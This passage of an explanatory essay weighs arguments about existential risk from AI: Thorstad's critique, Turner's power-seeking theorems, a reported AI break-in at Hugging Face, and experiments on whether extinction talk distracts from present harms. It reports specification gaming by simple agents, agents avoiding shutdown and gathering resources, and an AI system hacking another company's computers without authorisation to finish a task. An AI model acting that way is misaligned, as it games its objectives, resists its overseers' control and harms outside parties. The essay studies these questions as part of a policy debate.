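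He accepts that money would help him achieve many of his goals. But he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. We need the third claim to expect a catastrophe, but he thinks its defenders have mostly argued for the first.

One defence is that developers can't specify exactly what they want. Researchers rewarded one agent for reducing the number of dry tomato plants it could see, and it learned to put a bucket over its head. Another, trained to open chests with keys, began to collect keys and ignore the chests. Thorstad replies that these were very simple systems, and that an AI can be misaligned merely by caring slightly too much about green tea. Language models understand far more about morality than those systems did. When he asked GPT-4o whether it would give everyone tumours to find a cure for cancer faster, it refused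 and explained why.

The other defence is a set of theorems by Alexander Turner and colleagues, who count the goals an agent might have. Suppose an agent can shut down or stay on, and staying on lets it reach any one of nine other states. If we assign ten different rewards to the ten states in every possible order, shutdown gets the highest reward in a tenth of the orders. So most possible goals give the agent a reason to stay on, and Turner and colleagues conjecture that such agents would tend to gather resources at others' expense.

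Thorstad objects that avoiding shutdown is a long way from disempowering humanity. He also imagines replacing the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states, such as counting sheep, that the agent can never leave. If Dreamland contains 91 of 100 states, it contains the top-ranked state in 91% of possible rankings, so the same counting argument implies that most agents would choose to go there and stay. Either this gives developers an easy way to make AIs harmless, or a clever agent will recognize that Dreamland's states are much alike, in which case counting states is not a good way to predict its choices.

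His last objection is that training doesn't pick goals at random. There are far more ways to harm an old woman crossing the road than to help her, but this doesn't make a decent person likely to harm her. This is a good objection to the theorems but less reassuring about real AIs, because it assumes training will give them roughly decent values, which people who worry about alignment doubt.

Thorstad concludes that governments and donors have given existential risk from AI more attention than these arguments justify. Since many longtermists consider AI the leading existential risk this century, he thinks doubts about that risk also weaken the case for longtermism and make work on poverty, global health and climate change more attractive by comparison. But a longtermist who accepted his critique might instead move her money to preventing pandemics.

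His two objections are stronger together. On Greaves and MacAskill's restricted estimate of 10^14 future people, $100 spent on AI safety does as much good as saving 100 lives, while $100 spent on bednets saves 0.025. Their figure assumes a 0.1% chance of an AI catastrophe this century, so bednets would do more good only if the chance were below about 1 in 4 million. Failing to prove that AIs will seek power can't justify a probability that low. But with 10^11 future people, as in the model with a constant 10% risk, spending on AI safety does only four times as much good as spending on bednets, and the two are equal if the chance of catastrophe is 1 in 4,000.

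### What the break-in at Hugging Face adds

In July, a month after Thorstad's paper appeared, OpenAI disclosed the break-in at Hugging Face, in which a capable AI system took harmful action against an outside company without authorisation. Earlier debates about misaligned AI had relied mostly on thought experiments and on toy systems like the agent with the bucket.

The break-in weakens Thorstad's reply about moral understanding. OpenAI's models could presumably have explained why it is wrong to break into another company's computers. GPT-4o's refusal to spread tumours shows that a model can give the right answer in a conversation, but such a model may still act differently when it has a task to finish and the means to cheat.

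The incident doesn't establish Catastrophic Goal Pursuit. An AI can break into a computer to complete a task without wanting power for its own sake or being willing to disempower humanity to get it. Breaking into one company's servers is also very far from controlling the world. We can't tell from a single incident how often such behaviour occurs or whether better training would remove it. The incident also gives us no information about the risk humanity will face in the year 3000, so it doesn't affect the arguments about fading effects and later risk.

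How much an incident should change someone's estimate of AI risk depends on their starting estimate. Suppose the incident is three times as likely to happen in a world where AI will cause an existential catastrophe as in one where it won't. The worried participants in the Forecasting Research Institute's project had a median estimate of 20%, which should rise to about 43%. The sceptics' median of 0.12% should rise to about 0.36%. As before, only the worried group's estimate would be one that most people find intolerable.

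It would take about five independent pieces of evidence of this strength to raise a sceptic's estimate to 20%, and several break-ins by similar models wouldn't count as independent. So in 2026 people's conclusions still depend heavily on their prior beliefs, though that could change as independent evidence accumulates.

### Whether talk of extinction distracts from present harms

If evidence about extinction is so uncertain, it may seem better to concentrate on harms that AI already causes. *Nature*'s editorial "Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today" (2023) argued that the image of an all-powerful machine encourages countries to race to build one. It argued that this image also helps technology companies by attracting investment and weakening the case for regulation, and lets a narrow group of executives and technologists dominate the conversation.

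Lazar, Howard and Narayanan (2023) made a more careful case in *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* They argued that people misusing AI could cause whatever harm we fear from a rogue AI, and much sooner. Governments can also act on present harms without waiting for a scientific breakthrough. They wanted extreme risks to remain part of the conversation without dominating it. Their argument depended partly on the belief that runaway AI was still some way off, which fewer people would take for granted now.

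The philosopher Huw Price replied to Nature's editorial in *Big bang, low bar* (2024). The title is a slogan for the safety engineering rule that the worse a possible failure would be, the less likely it must be before we can ignore it. Commercial aviation has roughly 100,000 flights a day and about three serious accidents a year, or about one accident per 10 million flights. Price suggests this rate as a crude upper limit on the risk we should accept from an AI that could kill everyone. He thinks Nature's editors couldn't possibly have had the expertise to rule out the danger with that much confidence, and he sees no reason not to care about both present and future risks.

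Price and Thorstad put the burden of proof on opposite sides. Thorstad wants a strong argument for the danger before governments and donors give it so much attention, while Price wants a strong argument against the danger before anyone dismisses it. Evidence can't settle which of them is right, because that depends on which mistake would be worse, which is partly a value judgement. Price's rule is a convincing reason to study a risk, but a donor can't use it to decide how to divide her money, since there is no strong argument against the danger of engineered pandemics or nuclear war either.

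The claim that one concern crowds out the other is factual, and Hoes and Gilardi tested it in three online experiments with 10,800 people, reported in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). The first, in February 2024, had 3,000 American participants. The second, in May, had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third, in June, had 4,800 Americans. Participants read five news headlines with short introductions about AI's existential risks, its immediate harms or its benefits, except for a control group, which read none. All participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these were, or how large their impact would be.

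Headlines about existential risk raised participants' ratings of AI's ability to cause a catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. The headlines did not consistently reduce concern about immediate harms such as bias, misinformation and job losses. In the third experiment, participants in every group rated these harms as more likely than existential ones.

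One result did point towards distraction. In the second experiment, people who read about existential risk rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance after correction for the number of hypotheses. In the third experiment, the difference was 0.11 points in the other direction. Overall, the experiments are good evidence that a few alarming headlines don't make people stop caring about present harms, but they can't show what years of such headlines do. Participants could also rate every risk highly, since raising one rating didn't require lowering another.

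Talk of extinction may not win much public support. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested messages on 1,063 people and argue in *From Catastrophic to Concrete* that warnings about extinction have failed to produce lasting public action. They found messages about jobs, relationships and mental health more promising. Several of the researchers work for organisations that campaign or advise on AI, so they have a practical interest in finding messages that work.

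Critics of extinction talk worry mostly about money and legislative time, which are limited in a way that public opinion is not. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* reports that Britain's House of Lords warned that exaggerated fears for human existence must not distract policymakers from more immediate problems. If a parliament has ten days for AI legislation and spends four on extinction, it has six left for everything else, however worried voters are about bias.

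The evidence from 2023, when concern about extinction first became prominent, is mixed. In August the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI, $1.33 million over three years, nearly four times as much per year as its 2021 grant of $570,000 over five years. President Biden's executive order on AI in October covered bias, fraud, privacy and lost jobs. But at Britain's AI Safety Summit in November, three of the four roundtables on risk dealt with subjects related to existential risk, and only one with democracy, civil rights and fairness. None of this shows how the money and time would have been divided if nobody had mentioned extinction.
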